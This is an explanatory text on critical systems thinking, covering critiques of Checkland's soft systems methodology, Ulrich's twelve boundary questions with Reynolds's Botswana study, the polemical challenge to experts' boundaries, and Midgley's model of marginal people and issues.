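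Checkland claims only that people in an SSM study reached the chosen change through a well-organised debate, not that the change is correct. The critics argue that a debate does little to justify its outcome if some participants are afraid to speak. A prisoner who depends on the governor for privileges has good reason not to argue with the governor about visits. If the prisoner keeps quiet, the accommodation will probably suit the governor, and the study will make it look as if everyone accepted it.

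Checkland had already given one answer in 1981, when he wrote that analysts are free to choose any relevant system, including one that implies radical change. In the prison example, they could model the prison as its inmates see it. Later in the 1980s, he added the analysis of politics to SSM.

Checkland's broadest reply, in his retrospective, distinguishes methodology from method. SSM is a set of principles, which each user turns into a particular method for a particular situation. Checkland holds that a given use may be conservative or "managerialist" but SSM itself cannot be, and that outsiders can only judge the user, the principles and the situation together. He had argued similarly in 1972 that if a study goes badly, the user may have been incompetent, and if it goes well, an improvised approach might have done even better.

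Houghton and Ledington mostly side with Checkland, because Jackson offered no evidence that SSM cannot deal with complex social situations. But they observe that SSM's developers had come to put learning ahead of change, which makes radical results less likely.

Checkland's reply that nobody can generalise about SSM from its uses answers the claim that SSM can never help the oppressed. A practitioner can list prisoners as issue owners, model their worldviews and press for changes that the governor dislikes. But the same reply would also rule out crediting SSM with good results, as Checkland and Poulter do when they promise that even rough-and-ready use will improve the participants' thinking.

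The reply also does not address the principles, which critics can assess without case studies. The practitioner chooses the issue owners, and any change has to be culturally feasible, which in practice allows powerful people to block it. Checkland and Poulter advise practitioners to involve, as closely as possible, those who could authorise action. This is sensible advice for getting something done, but they do not require the same for people who would bear the consequences. The analysis of politics only partly makes up for this. Checkland admits that many organisations lack the confidence to discuss power openly, so a practitioner may know that a debate is not free and be unable to say so.

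Dwivedi and Midgley report that Jackson's early critique later informed his account of the strengths and weaknesses of soft methods, within a framework that also includes other approaches. This account is easier to defend than his original charge, because SSM's users could need another approach when power is unequal even if SSM does not always favour the powerful.

Checkland endorses rules that his colleague Sue Holwell proposed in 1997 for deciding whether a study counts as SSM. Users must accept that people continually construct social reality. They must explore the situation with explicit intellectual devices, including models based on declared worldviews. They must also understand the situation's history and politics, and work through debate towards an accommodation. A prison governor could do all this with the staff, and compare punishment, security and rehabilitation in good faith,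 without involving any prisoners.

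## What do Ulrich's twelve boundary questions ask?

Three of the twelve questions in Ulrich's critical systems heuristics (CSH) are about people who bear a plan's consequences without taking part in it, which makes it harder to overlook the prisoners. "Heuristics" comes from the Greek verb for discovering, and the questions help people discover the boundary judgments behind a claim. Ulrich uses "claim" for anything that people put forward as relevant and valid, such as a definition of a problem, a proposed solution or a verdict on whether a project has worked.

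### Four sources, three questions each

The questions fall into four groups, one for each source from which a claim draws its meaning and support: motivation, control, knowledge and legitimacy. Ulrich, in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, attaches a short definition to each question. In plain words, the twelve are:

| Source | Stakeholder | Concern | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
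| **Motivation** | 1. Beneficiary: whose interests does the plan serve? | 2. Purpose: what are its consequences? | 3. Measure of improvement: how can anyone tell that the consequences, taken together, are an improvement? |
| **Control** | 4. Decision maker: who can change the measure of improvement? | 5. Resources: which conditions of success does the decision maker control? | 6. Decision environment: which conditions of success does the decision maker not control? |
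| **Knowledge** | 7. Expert: who provides knowledge and experience? | 8. Expertise: what counts as relevant knowledge? | 9. Guarantor: what do those involved rely on to assure them of success? |
| **Legitimacy** | 10. Witness: who argues the case of people who are affected but not involved? | 11. Emancipation: what frees those people from the assumptions and promises of those involved? | 12. Worldview: which ideas of improvement count, and how do people reconcile them? |

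In each group, the first question is about a kind of stakeholder, the second is about that stakeholder's main concern, and the third is about a difficulty in meeting that concern, often because it competes with others. Ulrich gives each source three questions because people need to settle which aspects of a situation are relevant, and also to know who decided that and how to handle disagreement about it.

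Some of the definitions differ from everyday usage. The purpose of a plan is its consequences, whatever its designers intended, so "a university of crime" could be a correct answer to question 2 for a prison. The decision maker is whoever can change the measure of improvement. If a ministry judges prisons by the number of escapes but could switch to reoffending rates, the ministry is the decision maker, even though the governor runs the prison.

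The decision environment is partly about accountability. Ulrich and Reynolds argue that some conditions of success, including expert knowledge, should stay outside the decision maker's control so that others can keep the plan in check. For example, a prison inspector whom the governor could dismiss would provide little check on the prison.

Questions 1 to 9, which adapt Churchman's earlier conditions for a system, concern the involved. Questions 10 to 12 concern the affected. Reynolds (1998), in *‘Unfolding’ natural resource-use information systems*, explains that Ulrich uses "affected" only for people who have to live with the outcome and cannot voice their concerns. This excludes a planner whose reputation depends on the result, because the planner can speak up. One person can hold several of these roles. A prisoner who learns a trade in the workshop is a beneficiary, but is also among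 the affected if the dust damages the prisoner's lungs and nobody asked about it.

A master's student who had used the questions in interviews told Ulrich that people appreciated the idea but found the wording hard to understand. Ulrich replied that most people can manage with a shorter version, or just the names of the categories, once they understand what each question is for.

### "Is" and "ought"

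People answer every question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. Ulrich calls the first set of answers an actual map and the second an ideal map.

In the earlier invented example, a hospital saves £800 on each hip patient by sending them home early, at some cost to the council and to relatives. Its manager might say that the beneficiary is the hospital's budget and ought to be the patient. The manager might also say that the measure of improvement is bed-days saved and ought to be how well patients can walk three months later.

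The "is" and "ought" answers each cover both facts and values, so Ulrich warns against treating the "is" answers as the facts and the "ought" answers as the values. The "is" answers include the values that people have built into a plan, such as the hospital's preference for empty beds. The "ought" answers include the facts that people should take into account, such as patients' ability to walk. Even a plain statement of fact involves an "ought" judgment, because the person making it is also asserting that the fact deserves attention.

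A gap between the two answers reveals a boundary judgment that someone needs to defend or change, but does not show which answer is wrong. The manager may be measuring the wrong thing, or walking after three months may depend on too many other factors to be a fair measure of a hospital.

Ulrich and Reynolds find that many people prefer to start with the "ought" questions. Among strangers, talking about hopes helps build trust before anyone has to criticise the present arrangements. It also makes the later criticism more honest. For example, "The plan neglects relatives" sounds like an observation, but it depends on the view that relatives ought to count. An evaluator who has already stated that view cannot easily present the criticism as neutral.

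### Reference systems

The answers to the twelve questions make up a reference system, the set of boundary judgments on which a claim's meaning and validity depend. People with different reference systems can argue for a long time without noticing that they are discussing different things. When the hospital manager says that early discharge works and a patient's daughter says that it doesn't, he is talking about a ward and its budget, and she is talking about a household.

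The answers also depend on one another. If the hospital decides that relatives ought to be among the beneficiaries, its measure of improvement has to include their time. Saving their time takes home-care staff, whom the council employs, so the hospital can no longer be the only decision maker. Relatives know best how long the work takes, so their experience becomes part of the relevant expertise. Ulrich and Reynolds therefore let people start with any question and expect them to revise earlier answers as they go. They advise beginners to work through motivation, control, knowledge and legitimacy in that order, and to drop the order when it hinders them.

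Ulrich and Reynolds distinguish two ways to use the results. In boundary reflection, people compare their own "is" and "ought" answers and ask whether to revise them. In boundary discourse, they compare their answers with someone else's. The manager and the daughter might then agree that the issue is who should provide care in the first week at home, even if they still disagree about the solution.

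The comparison differs from the one in soft systems methodology, where people compare a model with a situation they consider problematic. Ulrich and Reynolds object that any description of the situation is already selective, so it cannot be an independent test of the model. For example, the daughter and the manager would disagree about the situation before either had drawn a model.

### Facts, values and boundaries

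Boundary judgments determine which facts and values are treated as relevant, but facts and values can also change the boundary judgments. Ulrich calls this interdependence the "eternal triangle", and he calls examining each of the three in light of the other two "systemic triangulation".

At first, the hospital manager's boundary is the ward. The relevant fact is the £800 saving, and the relevant value is the efficient use of beds. Then a nurse reports that a third of the relatives have taken unpaid leave. The manager can accept that this is true and still call it irrelevant, since relatives are not part of the ward. If he counts it, he has moved the boundary to include them. It then also matters whether it is fair to give people work without asking them. This new value makes other facts relevant, such as whether anyone asked the relatives beforehand and which of them could least afford to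 lose the pay.

The change can also start with a value. Suppose the manager comes to care more about patients' independence than about how quickly they leave. He then needs to know whether they can climb the stairs at home, and he has to consider the months after they leave as well as their days on the ward.

This affects whether the £800 is a good reason for early discharge, but not whether it is a correct record of ward costs. Ulrich and Reynolds conclude that accusing opponents of getting their facts and values wrong is of little use when those opponents are reasoning within a different boundary. This is good advice for the manager and the daughter, but if someone has made up a figure, the accusation is the right response.

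### The guarantor, and how it can be false

In CSH, the guarantor is whatever the involved rely on for assurance that a plan will bring improvement. It may be a person, but most of Ulrich's examples are not. They include expert consensus, stakeholder involvement, the experience and intuition of those involved, and political support.

People need such assurances, because nobody would start a project without some reason to expect success. But Reynolds (2001), in *Co-guarantor attributes*, quotes a warning from Ulrich's 1983 book that sources of guarantee are bound to become sources of deception once planners forget that they might be false, and that every design lacks a complete guarantee.

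The simplest kind of false guarantor is poor or incomplete expertise. One example is the 1984 consensus that PFOA was harmless at low exposure, which DuPont's executives relied on. Ulrich and Reynolds also warn about experts whose authority leaves no room for uncertainty or other points of view.

A guarantor can also mislead even when every figure is accurate. Suppose the hospital relies on its low readmission rate as proof that early discharge is safe. The rate will stay low if patients who get worse go to a different hospital or die at home, so the manager may be reassured while early discharge is harming patients. He could discover this by asking what happens to patients who do not come back, but not by checking the arithmetic.

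Reynolds treats guarantors as partial supports that need one another, and calls them "co-guarantors", a term Ulrich had used for the people, including members of the public, who ought to count as experts in planning a health system. Reynolds bases his version on an early theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who linked knowledge to human interests in controlling the world, understanding other people and being free from coercion. From these he derives three standards for expert support:

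- **Objectivity:** experts represent the world rigorously, draw on a wide range of sources and disclose their biases.
- **Complementarity:** people from other disciplines, and people with informal knowledge, examine the experts' work.
- **Social critique:** the wider public, and especially the affected, judge whose purposes the work serves.

Each of these becomes a false guarantor if people do it badly or treat it as enough by itself. Reynolds's examples of relying too heavily on objectivity include early attempts to model the whole world by computer and qualitative researchers treating a large number of participants as proof of quality. The standard of social critique has an advantage over the other two because it lies at least partly outside the experts' control. For example, the hospital can commission another statistical review whenever it likes, but it cannot decide what relatives will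 say about the plan.

### The witness

In CSH, a witness is more like an advocate than a bystander who reports what happened. Witnesses argue the case of those who are affected but not involved, including any who cannot argue it themselves. Ulrich names future generations and non-human nature as examples.

At the hospital, a nurse who refuses to send a confused man home to an empty flat is acting as his witness. A finance officer who reports that complaints have risen by a tenth is acting as a witness only if the officer also argues for the people who complained. The distinction matters because planners often have plenty of data about the affected but nobody who takes their side.

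Ulrich's definition covers two separate judgments: who counts as a legitimate stakeholder and who speaks for those who cannot. Ulrich and Reynolds add a third, the basis on which a person claims to speak for others. The nurse knows the man and has seen him become lost on the ward, but a charity that claims to speak for all carers may have asked very few of them and may depend on the hospital for its funding. The "is" answer then names the charity, while the "ought" answer might name a representative the carers had chosen.

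This test works only where the people concerned could in principle object to their representative, as carers could by disowning a charity. When someone claims to represent people who are not yet born, asking the question makes that claim explicit so that others can dispute it, but nobody can ever confirm it.

### Emancipation

"Emancipation" is probably the hardest term on the list. Ulrich briefly defines it as the question of where legitimacy lies, but he describes the whole group of legitimacy questions the same way. In his longer and clearer wording, the question is what secures the emancipation of the affected from the "premises and promises" of the involved.

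The hospital assumes that home is the best place to recover and that a family will be there to help, and it promises that a carer will call twice a day. The "is" question asks what relatives can do if they doubt either the assumptions or the promise. Perhaps they can only complain after the patient has come home. The "ought" answer might be that they should be able to say no beforehand without the patient losing the bed, and to get advice from someone who does not work for the hospital.

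Having a witness does not guarantee emancipation. A skilled advocate might win each family £250 for its time, but in doing so accept the premise that families should provide the care. Ulrich and Reynolds include both compensation and rights among the possible answers to question 11. Compensation repays relatives for a loss the hospital has already decided they will bear, whereas a right to refuse lets them reopen the decision.

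Reynolds describes emancipation as liberation from oppressive material conditions and from "false consciousness", a term in critical social theory for mistaken beliefs that keep people subordinate. In his 1983 book, Ulrich wanted planners to start a process in which those affected reflect for themselves. This guards against planners misusing the category to tell people what they would want if they understood their own situation. If relatives have thought it over and are glad to have the patient home early, planners do not need to free them from that view.

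### Natural-resource planning in Botswana

Martin Reynolds used the whole framework in Botswana in the 1990s, as a doctoral student at the University of Manchester. From independence in 1966 to the late 1980s, Botswana's economy grew faster than any other developing country's, mainly because of diamonds, but the wealth was shared very unequally. More than two thirds of the population lived in rural areas and depended on crops, livestock and wildlife in a dry country with poor soil. Diamond revenue and foreign aid paid for a growing number of experts to assess these resources. Reynolds wanted to know why their work did so little to reduce rural poverty.

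From 1991, the experts increasingly used participatory rural appraisal. This is a set of mostly visual techniques, such as drawing village maps, that help local people describe their own land and problems. Its supporters tended to judge it by how many people took part. Reynolds cites one critic, Sarah White, who thought the lack of conflict in many participatory programmes should arouse suspicion, because some conflict should follow when people without a voice gain one.

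Reynolds evaluated three projects. One piloted participatory appraisal among extension officers, the government staff who advise rural communities. The Natural Resource Management Project supported schemes in which communities managed their own resources. The Botswana Range Inventory and Monitoring Project, based in the Ministry of Agriculture, aimed to coordinate long-term planning better.

He began with an ideal map, which he drew up from background reading and his previous knowledge of the country. He then identified who filled each role in practice. In all three projects, the same four kinds of institution did so. Over the course of the fieldwork he spoke to 78 people, asking first about their own role, concerns and problems, and then about everyone else's. He kept a separate journal for each project, and what he learned about one often led him to revise his view of the other two. Ulrich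 and Reynolds report the main answers:

| Category | "Ought" | "Is" |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | The rural poor, future generations and non-human nature | Government departments, which claimed to act for the rural poor |
| Measure of improvement | Less rural poverty and natural resources in better condition | Participation and self-help projects (pilot); number of community schemes (management project); economic output (range project) |
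| Decision maker | The people who use communal land | Donor agencies, which provided much of the money |
| Expert | The same people, informed by natural and social scientists | Consultants from universities and private firms |
| Guarantor | Competent professional and lay knowledge, without relying solely on statistics, on facilitation or on the loudest voices | High participation (pilot); monitoring with economic indices (range project) |
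| Witness | Citizens collectively, for everyone affected now and in future | Non-government organisations |
| Worldview | Open handling of conflicts between economic growth, privatisation and fencing on one side and vulnerable livelihoods and nature on the other | Government handouts had made rural people passive (pilot); experts should drive development (management project); free markets reduce poverty best (range project) |

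In the "ought" column, the people who use communal land both make the decisions and provide much of the expertise. In the "is" column, each role belongs to a different institution, and none of these institutions consists of the rural poor. Reynolds's ideal answer on emancipation would let anyone harmed by resource planning challenge it, including private landowners and the diamond industry, who competed for access to communal resources. The affected therefore need not be poor, and classifying them as affected does not imply that they are right.

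Reynolds's main criticism of the pilot concerned its guarantor, because the project took high participation as a sign that poverty would fall. It trained extension officers to involve local people, on the theory that years of government generosity had left those people passive and the government should now step back. But the government was also privatising and fencing communal land, and much evidence since the mid-1970s had linked fencing with rural poverty. Reynolds suggested that emphasis on participation might distract from this evidence, and that the poor might gain more from access to land and control over resources.

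The management project treated the number of community schemes as evidence that ministries were working together. Reynolds asked whether the schemes bypassed the ministries, whether they made communities dependent on donors, and whether they reached the very poor at all. He also asked whether short-term foreign money allowed the government to move its own funds away from local rural development.

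The range project used participatory techniques to check information from remote sensing, such as satellite images. This meant rural people supplied data without gaining any say in what it was for. Reynolds warned that fencing land and privatising water might strengthen existing economic power, and he wanted democratic debate to come first in deciding policy.

All three projects used measures of success that could improve while rural people became poorer. This is the study's most useful finding, and it does not depend on accepting the whole ideal map, since each project claimed to help the rural poor. The findings about causes are weaker, because Reynolds phrased many of them as questions and a correlation between fencing and poverty does not show that one caused the other.

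Reynolds also set a boundary for the evaluation itself by interviewing government departments as the immediate beneficiaries. He assumed that they would represent the rural poor, and that non-government organisations would do so where the departments failed. He noted this assumption in his fieldwork records so that he could keep checking it, and he opened each report by stating his role, his purpose and his view of the main issues. Ulrich and Reynolds acknowledge that the study was largely "expert-driven", since Reynolds applied the categories and wrote most of the critique. But he invited comments on his interim reports, and more than 50 people from the three projects discussed the findings at a seminar at the University of Botswana.

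### Kant, Peirce and the choice of categories

Ulrich derives the categories from Immanuel Kant and interprets them through American pragmatism. Flood and Jackson (1991) explain the Kantian part in *Critical Systems Heuristics*. Kant argued that space and time are necessary for describing the world of natural science. Ulrich adds that describing social life also requires purposefulness, because plans mean something to the people they concern, and those people have their own intentions.

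Ulrich then adapts three of Kant's ideas as standards for criticising a plan. The idea of the world, which concerns what people can know, becomes the unreachable ideal of the whole system. The idea of man, which concerns what people may do, becomes a reminder to look for moral defects, above all in how a plan treats people who are affected but not involved. The idea of God, which concerns what people may hope for, becomes the guarantor, hence the odd name. Planners have no higher power to assure them of success, so they should collect as many imperfect assurances as they can and remember that these may fail.

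The pragmatist part comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who proposed in 1878 that our idea of a thing consists entirely of the practical effects we can conceive it to have. In the hospital example, "early discharge is an improvement" has no clear meaning until someone says what would happen, to whom, and how anyone could tell. Ulrich uses the twelve categories to sort these effects. Peirce used the principle to clarify what a claim means, and Ulrich also uses it to judge whether a claim is a valid basis for action.

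Ulrich and Reynolds say readers do not need the Kantian derivation because they can convince themselves that the categories are relevant by trying them out. Trying them out is a reasonable way to find out whether the questions are useful, but it cannot show that these twelve are the right ones or that a thirteenth would add nothing.

### Reviewing boundaries without setting them

Ulrich and Reynolds intend the twelve questions to bring boundary judgments to the surface so that people can review them. They say people often mistake the questions for a form that settles the boundary once it is filled in. Fixing the answers would turn the judgments into givens and remove them from further discussion, which is how they escaped attention in the first place.

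Ulrich also argues that no method can prove a boundary right, because the proof would require knowing which facts and values are relevant, and that knowledge already depends on a boundary. Even the choice of whom to consult is a boundary judgment. Ulrich therefore sees the choice of which boundary should guide action as a question of legitimacy that democratic institutions should decide. The questions help those institutions see what they are choosing between.

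Botswana's government could have gone through all twelve questions in public and still voted to fence the land. CSH would not show that the vote was mistaken, but the government would have to say who was supposed to benefit, what assured it that they would, and who had argued for the people losing their grazing. Those people might also question whether the vote was legitimate, since elections and parliaments have boundaries too. Future generations, for example, would have had no vote, although Reynolds placed them among the ideal beneficiaries.

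## How can people without expertise challenge an expert's boundary?

In Botswana, consultants had satellite images and economic indices that the herders who stood to lose their grazing could hardly check. Ulrich holds that people in this position can still make a sound challenge. They can use a boundary question to show that a claim rests on an undeclared choice, without claiming to know the right choice. His 1983 book calls this technique the polemical employment of boundary judgments.

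Ulrich lists several uses for his twelve questions, including challenging someone who hides boundary judgments or tries to impose them. The guiding question for a challenge is "Don't you claim too much?" He argues that without this use, boundary critique would depend on the goodwill of whoever is in control. *Sidewalk and Toronto* (2019), which applies the questions to a smart-city project, describes the target of these challenges as experts' claims about what is "objectively necessary".

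### The argument in four steps

1. An expert's conclusion depends on a boundary judgment about which facts, values and people count.
2. Expertise does not settle where that boundary ought to lie.
3. A challenger therefore needs only to show that another boundary is possible.
4. The expert must then qualify the conclusion, by stating the boundary within which it holds, or defend the choice of boundary on other grounds.

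The second step relies on the difference between "is" and "ought" answers. Vega Romero (2002) explains in *The Relevance Ulrich's Critical Systems* that Ulrich accepts that people need evidence, and hence expertise, to establish whether an "is" answer is correct. But he holds that nobody is an expert on the "ought" answers, since people who give them are making moral judgments.

The third step needs to be stricter, because some alternative boundaries don't change the conclusion. In the hospital example, counting the council's costs turned a saving into a loss. Counting the postage on the discharge letters would also move the boundary, but the manager could ignore it because the saving would remain.

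The fourth step assumes that anyone who proposes acting on a conclusion should give reasons to the people affected. *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice* (2019) makes this explicit by placing the burden of explanation on the experts. An expert who rejects this assumption can ignore the question, unless a court or regulator can demand an answer.

### Kant and the burden of proof

The word "polemical" comes from Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he considers how a believer should answer someone who flatly denies that God exists. Kant was certain that nobody would ever prove or disprove God's existence, because the question lies beyond all possible experience. The believer can therefore reply *non liquet*, "it is not clear", the formula Roman jurors used when they could not decide a case.

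Kant calls this kind of defence the polemical employment of reason. The believer only has to show that nobody can assert the opposite with certainty, or even as more likely, and does not have to show that the belief is true. Kant compares the believer to someone whose title to a property is imperfect but whose possession nobody can prove illegal.

Ulrich turns this defence into a means of criticism. Kant's believer uses it to keep a belief, while Ulrich's challenger uses it to make an expert give up an unqualified claim. The challenger need not believe anything about where the boundary should be, and so avoids the burden of proof. Someone who says that a plan will harm the poor has to produce evidence, which the expert can attack. It is a much smaller claim to say that the plan counts only people who can afford to take part, and could count the others too. Listeners can confirm this as soon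 as they see that the alternative makes sense.

In *Critically Systemic Discourse*, Ulrich (2001) adds that a challenger's alternative boundary may be openly subjective. Nobody can dismiss the challenger for lacking expertise, because expertise cannot justify the expert's boundary either.

Kant's version of the technique works only where nobody can know the answer, which suggests that a challenger can use it to dispute whose losses ought to count, but not to dismiss a measurement. Kant did not mind if opponents turned the argument on him. Likewise, if the challenger then calls the plan unjust, that claim depends on its own boundary judgment, which the expert may question.

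### Symmetry of critical competence

Ulrich calls the result "symmetry of critical competence", meaning that people with unequal knowledge, status and power are equally able to question a boundary judgment. They need no skills beyond those most people already have. Ulrich writes that experts and lay people "meet as equals" on boundary judgments. The symmetry extends only to criticism. An agronomist still knows more about soil than most people at a public meeting, and a ministry still controls its budget.

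Pohl (2020), in *Emancipatory boundary critique*, concludes that the people who have to bear a plan's consequences must decide on its underlying assumptions, because experts are lay people when it comes to those assumptions. This conclusion also requires a principle of fairness, such as that people should control what they will have to live with. Without such a principle, if nobody is an expert on where a boundary ought to lie, it follows only that experts should not decide alone. An elected government might have as good a claim to decide as the people affected.

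According to Vega Romero, Ulrich's 1983 book combined the challenge (polemical employment) with a dialogue between planners and witnesses and with the equality of all citizens. Ulrich wanted an institutional arrangement in which planners and witnesses needed each other to reach their goals, so that each could make the other reflect.

### Two questions about farming in Guyana

Ulrich's sample questions concern the North Rupununi District in south-west Guyana, home to the Makushi, an indigenous people. Ulrich and Reynolds took part in a project there with Makushi participants, environmental scientists and software specialists to develop computer tools for planning land use. The government and international companies were pressing for more timber, gold and fish from the region, and many land-use projects affected the Makushi without involving them.

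Ulrich imagines a plan to introduce a new farming method. His first question about it is the beneficiary question. The speaker is not sure who in the region will have the means and skills to adopt the method, and asks whether the plan will serve only those people. The planners have said that the plan will help local people, and the speaker has pointed out that some local people can't use the method.

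The planners can now limit their claim to the first group, offer the second group loans and training, or argue that it is right to begin with whoever can start soonest. The speaker has not proved that the second group will gain nothing. People in that group might find paid work in the new fields or buy cheaper food, but the planners have to make that case.

The second question is about worldview. The planners say that local people will benefit from a new way to make a living. The speaker wonders whether local people will want it, or will feel that it is not part of their cultural heritage. The planners have counted only income as an improvement, and the speaker suggests that keeping a way of life might count too.

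Part of this second question is factual, and the planners could answer it by asking people. Even if most would welcome the new method, the planners would not know how much weight to give the heritage of those who objected. The planners could also ask whom the speaker represents, since the question is about what "they" will want.

Suppose an agronomist tells a village meeting that a new dry-season crop will raise the average household's income by a quarter. A farmer asks which households she means, because the crop needs a pump and many people do not own one. An expert may have good answers to questions like this.

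The agronomist replies that she has visited all 200 households and that 120 of them can start with the equipment they have. The other 80 will lose nothing, because the crop takes none of their land or water, and they can borrow pumps from the second year. She adds that 60 households ran short of food last year, and waiting until everyone can join would leave them hungry for another season.

The farmer accepts this but asks who will help the 80 households when the other 120 are busy, because neighbours clear one another's cassava fields in the same weeks that the new crop needs planting.

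The agronomist admits that she counted land and water but not shared work. She withdraws her statement that the 80 will lose nothing and says she cannot tell the village how much its work parties are worth. She still recommends planting, because hunger is more urgent and the village can drop the crop after one season.

Her first reply is strong because it supplies facts the farmer lacked and defends her boundary with a reason that anyone at the meeting can weigh. She still has to narrow her claim after the farmer's second question, even though the farmer is no expert on the crop and has not shown that anyone will be worse off. Her recommendation stands, but the villagers can now reject it without disputing any of her science.

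### Habermas's free discourse

Jürgen Habermas had set a much higher standard for such meetings. In what he called an ideal speech situation, influence, power and skill are equally distributed, and the participants yield only to the better argument. A consensus reached under these conditions justifies the claim they agree on. The village meeting falls short if, for example, the agronomist decides who can borrow a pump.

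Ulrich sees three barriers to justifying claims in this way. First, people seldom reach consensus. Second, when they do, it justifies their claim only to the extent that their discussion came close to the ideal. Third, even an ideal discussion has to stop somewhere, so it always rests on some boundary judgments that nobody has justified. Ulrich also discusses a 1986 paper by Lyytinen and Hirschheim, who applied Habermas's theory to information systems in organisations and found that the systems broke basic rules of free discussion. For example, a clerk who can only fill in boxes on a screen cannot argue about what the boxes should be.

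Ulrich therefore uses discussion only to criticise claims, not to validate them. He says this does not require equal power, equal skill or the goodwill of the other side. It does not require consensus either, since one person's question can expose an undeclared choice even if nobody else wants it exposed. He keeps full justification as an ideal, to show people where their actual arguments fall short.

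However, Ulrich says that for a challenge to work, the undeclared choice must become obvious to everyone concerned and, where necessary, to a wider public. The challenger must therefore be able to speak, and others must listen. A farmer who fears losing the loan of a pump may keep quiet.

Ulrich leaves decisions such as whether to plant the crop to democratic institutions. His model lets criticism begin before people have the conditions Habermas wanted, such as the freedom to speak without fear, but the community still needs some of those conditions for a fair vote.

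### What experts still know

Experts often know more than other people about what crosses a boundary. DuPont's neighbours could not ask about PFOA in their tap water until someone told them it was there. In Guyana, a hydrologist might know that fertiliser from the new fields would reach a fishing village downstream. The hydrologist is an authority on where the fertiliser goes, but not on whether the village's fish ought to count. But people cannot dispute an omission they don't know about, so they need experts who disclose what they know, or experts of their own.

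Ulrich's broad use of "boundary judgment" weakens this reply. He holds that any failure of argument, including an error of analysis, amounts to a boundary judgment because it leaves out something relevant. By that definition, a mistake in the hydrologist's model is also a boundary judgment, and most villagers are less able than the hydrologist to find it. The villagers are the hydrologist's equals only in judging what ought to count.

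Vega Romero makes almost the opposite objection, that Ulrich confines affected people to intuition. On this reading, they may criticise the planners' values, but they do not question how the planners' knowledge came about or draw up their own plan. The objection draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's work on how knowledge and power reinforce each other.

In Ulrich's defence, he says that challengers can do without expertise, but he doesn't forbid them to use it. They can also use his questions about experts and expertise to ask whose knowledge counts. The farmer at the meeting knew something about labour that the agronomist had missed, and *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice* treats such local knowledge as a qualification to criticise. But Vega Romero is right about the alternative plan, because if the villagers only ask questions, the agronomist's plan remains the only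 one under discussion.

### When to stop asking

A challenger can keep raising alternatives indefinitely. After pumps and labour, the farmer could ask about the river, the birds and the next generation, while 60 households wait for food. The agronomist's best reply is to state clearly what her conclusion covers, then ask the farmer why anything else she left out would change the decision. This gives the challenger a small burden of proof, which Ulrich meant his argument to avoid.

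It is worth accepting, partly because powerful people can use boundary questions too. Ulrich says everyone has an equal right to question other people's boundary judgments. A timber company could therefore question every study that recommended protecting a forest in the same way, and it could afford to continue for longer than a village could.

### A choice is not yet a mistake

Showing that an expert made a choice does not show that it was a bad one. Ulrich can accept this, because the challenge is only meant to refute the claim that the facts alone require the plan. But he exaggerates when he writes that experts lose any advantage of expertise and status once attention turns to their boundary judgments. The agronomist still knew more about the crop than anyone else at the meeting, and she had good reasons for going ahead.

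To show that a boundary was wrong, a challenger has to argue for another one, usually with evidence. Anyone could have exposed DuPont's choice of boundary by asking whose losses the company had counted. But it took a good deal of expertise to estimate the health costs, as Shapira and Zingales did, and show how much that choice mattered.

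## How do people and issues end up at the margin of a system?

A boundary can remain unchanged for years after a challenger exposes it and argues well for a wider one. In his doctoral thesis, *Unity and Pluralism*, Midgley (1992) proposed a model of what keeps a disputed boundary in place. The model deals with people and issues that one group leaves out and another wants to include.

### Between two boundaries

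In the model, two groups draw different boundaries around the same matter, a narrower primary boundary and a wider secondary one. Each boundary is associated with an ethic, meaning the values on which people act. People and issues inside the secondary boundary but outside the primary one are marginal.

Midgley compares the margin of a system to the margin of a page, which lies between the edge of the writing and the edge of the paper. In the same way, people are marginal only if somebody draws a wider boundary that includes them. If nobody does, they are excluded, and nobody in the dispute is thinking about them.

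Midgley's main example in *Systems Thinking for Community Involvement in Policy Analysis* is unemployment. He describes a firm whose managers pay decent wages and care about their staff, but do not think they owe anything to unemployed people in the town. Local activists think the firm shares responsibility for unemployment. The unemployed lie between the managers' boundary, which includes the workforce, and the activists' wider boundary, which includes the town.

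Midgley had noticed in his own projects that many such conflicts do not get resolved, although people tend to assume they do. These conflicts can last for years or even generations, and he wanted to know what made them so stable.

### Sacred and profane

According to Midgley, people give whatever lies in the margin a special status, either sacred or profane. In his model, "sacred" means valued and "profane" means devalued, whether or not religion is involved. The sociologist Émile Durkheim had instead used "profane" for whatever is ordinary, as *The rules we live by*, a paper on Bulgaria's ban on face veils, explains. Midgley preferred these words to neutral ones because they convey how strongly people feel.

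Midgley took the terms from anthropology, especially Mary Douglas's book *Purity and Danger* (1966). Douglas argued that Leviticus forbids eating certain animals because they do not fit its categories. The pig, for example, has cloven hooves but does not chew the cud. Midgley applied a similar idea in his model to people and issues that fall between two boundaries.

Each status supports one of the boundaries:

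| | Profane | Sacred |
|---|---|---|
| How people see the unemployed | Scroungers who waste taxpayers' money | The vanguard of a new political movement |
| Boundary this supports | The narrower one, around the workforce | The wider one, around the town |
| What it justifies | The firm can ignore unemployment | The firm should help to deal with it |

The statuses work partly by contrast. When people despise those without jobs, those with jobs seem more deserving, and it looks reasonable for the firm to care only about its staff.

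Some people usually see a marginal group as sacred while others see it as profane. In his early twenties, Midgley handed out leaflets for a political party outside employment exchanges, and he later realised that he had been treating the unemployed as sacred. Other people saw them as scroungers. The conflict becomes stable when institutions make one view dominant.

### Ritual

Institutions do this largely through ritual, which Midgley defines as behaviour with stereotyped elements that express wider social concerns. Once a ritual is established, nobody has to keep arguing for the view it expresses. Midgley was unemployed for three years in the early 1980s and had to sign a register every week to declare that he was available for work. "Signing on" gave officials information they needed, but he also experienced it as a ritual humiliation that expressed the view that unemployed people are profane.

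Midgley's diagram of the model shows a small oval, the primary boundary, inside a larger one, the secondary boundary. A peak above each oval represents its ethic, and an explosion between the peaks represents the conflict between the two ethics. The space between the ovals is the margin, which takes on sacred or profane status. Ritual is at the top of the diagram because it expresses the whole arrangement and helps to support it.

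The arrangement is hard to change when it reflects a conflict that runs through a whole society. Midgley thinks unemployment reflects such a conflict, between capitalism and the liberal ideal of equal citizenship. Firms could not compete if they had to look after everyone in their towns as they look after their employees, but a society that let the unemployed starve would abandon the idea that all citizens have equal value. Keeping the unemployed neither fully inside nor fully outside preserves both principles.

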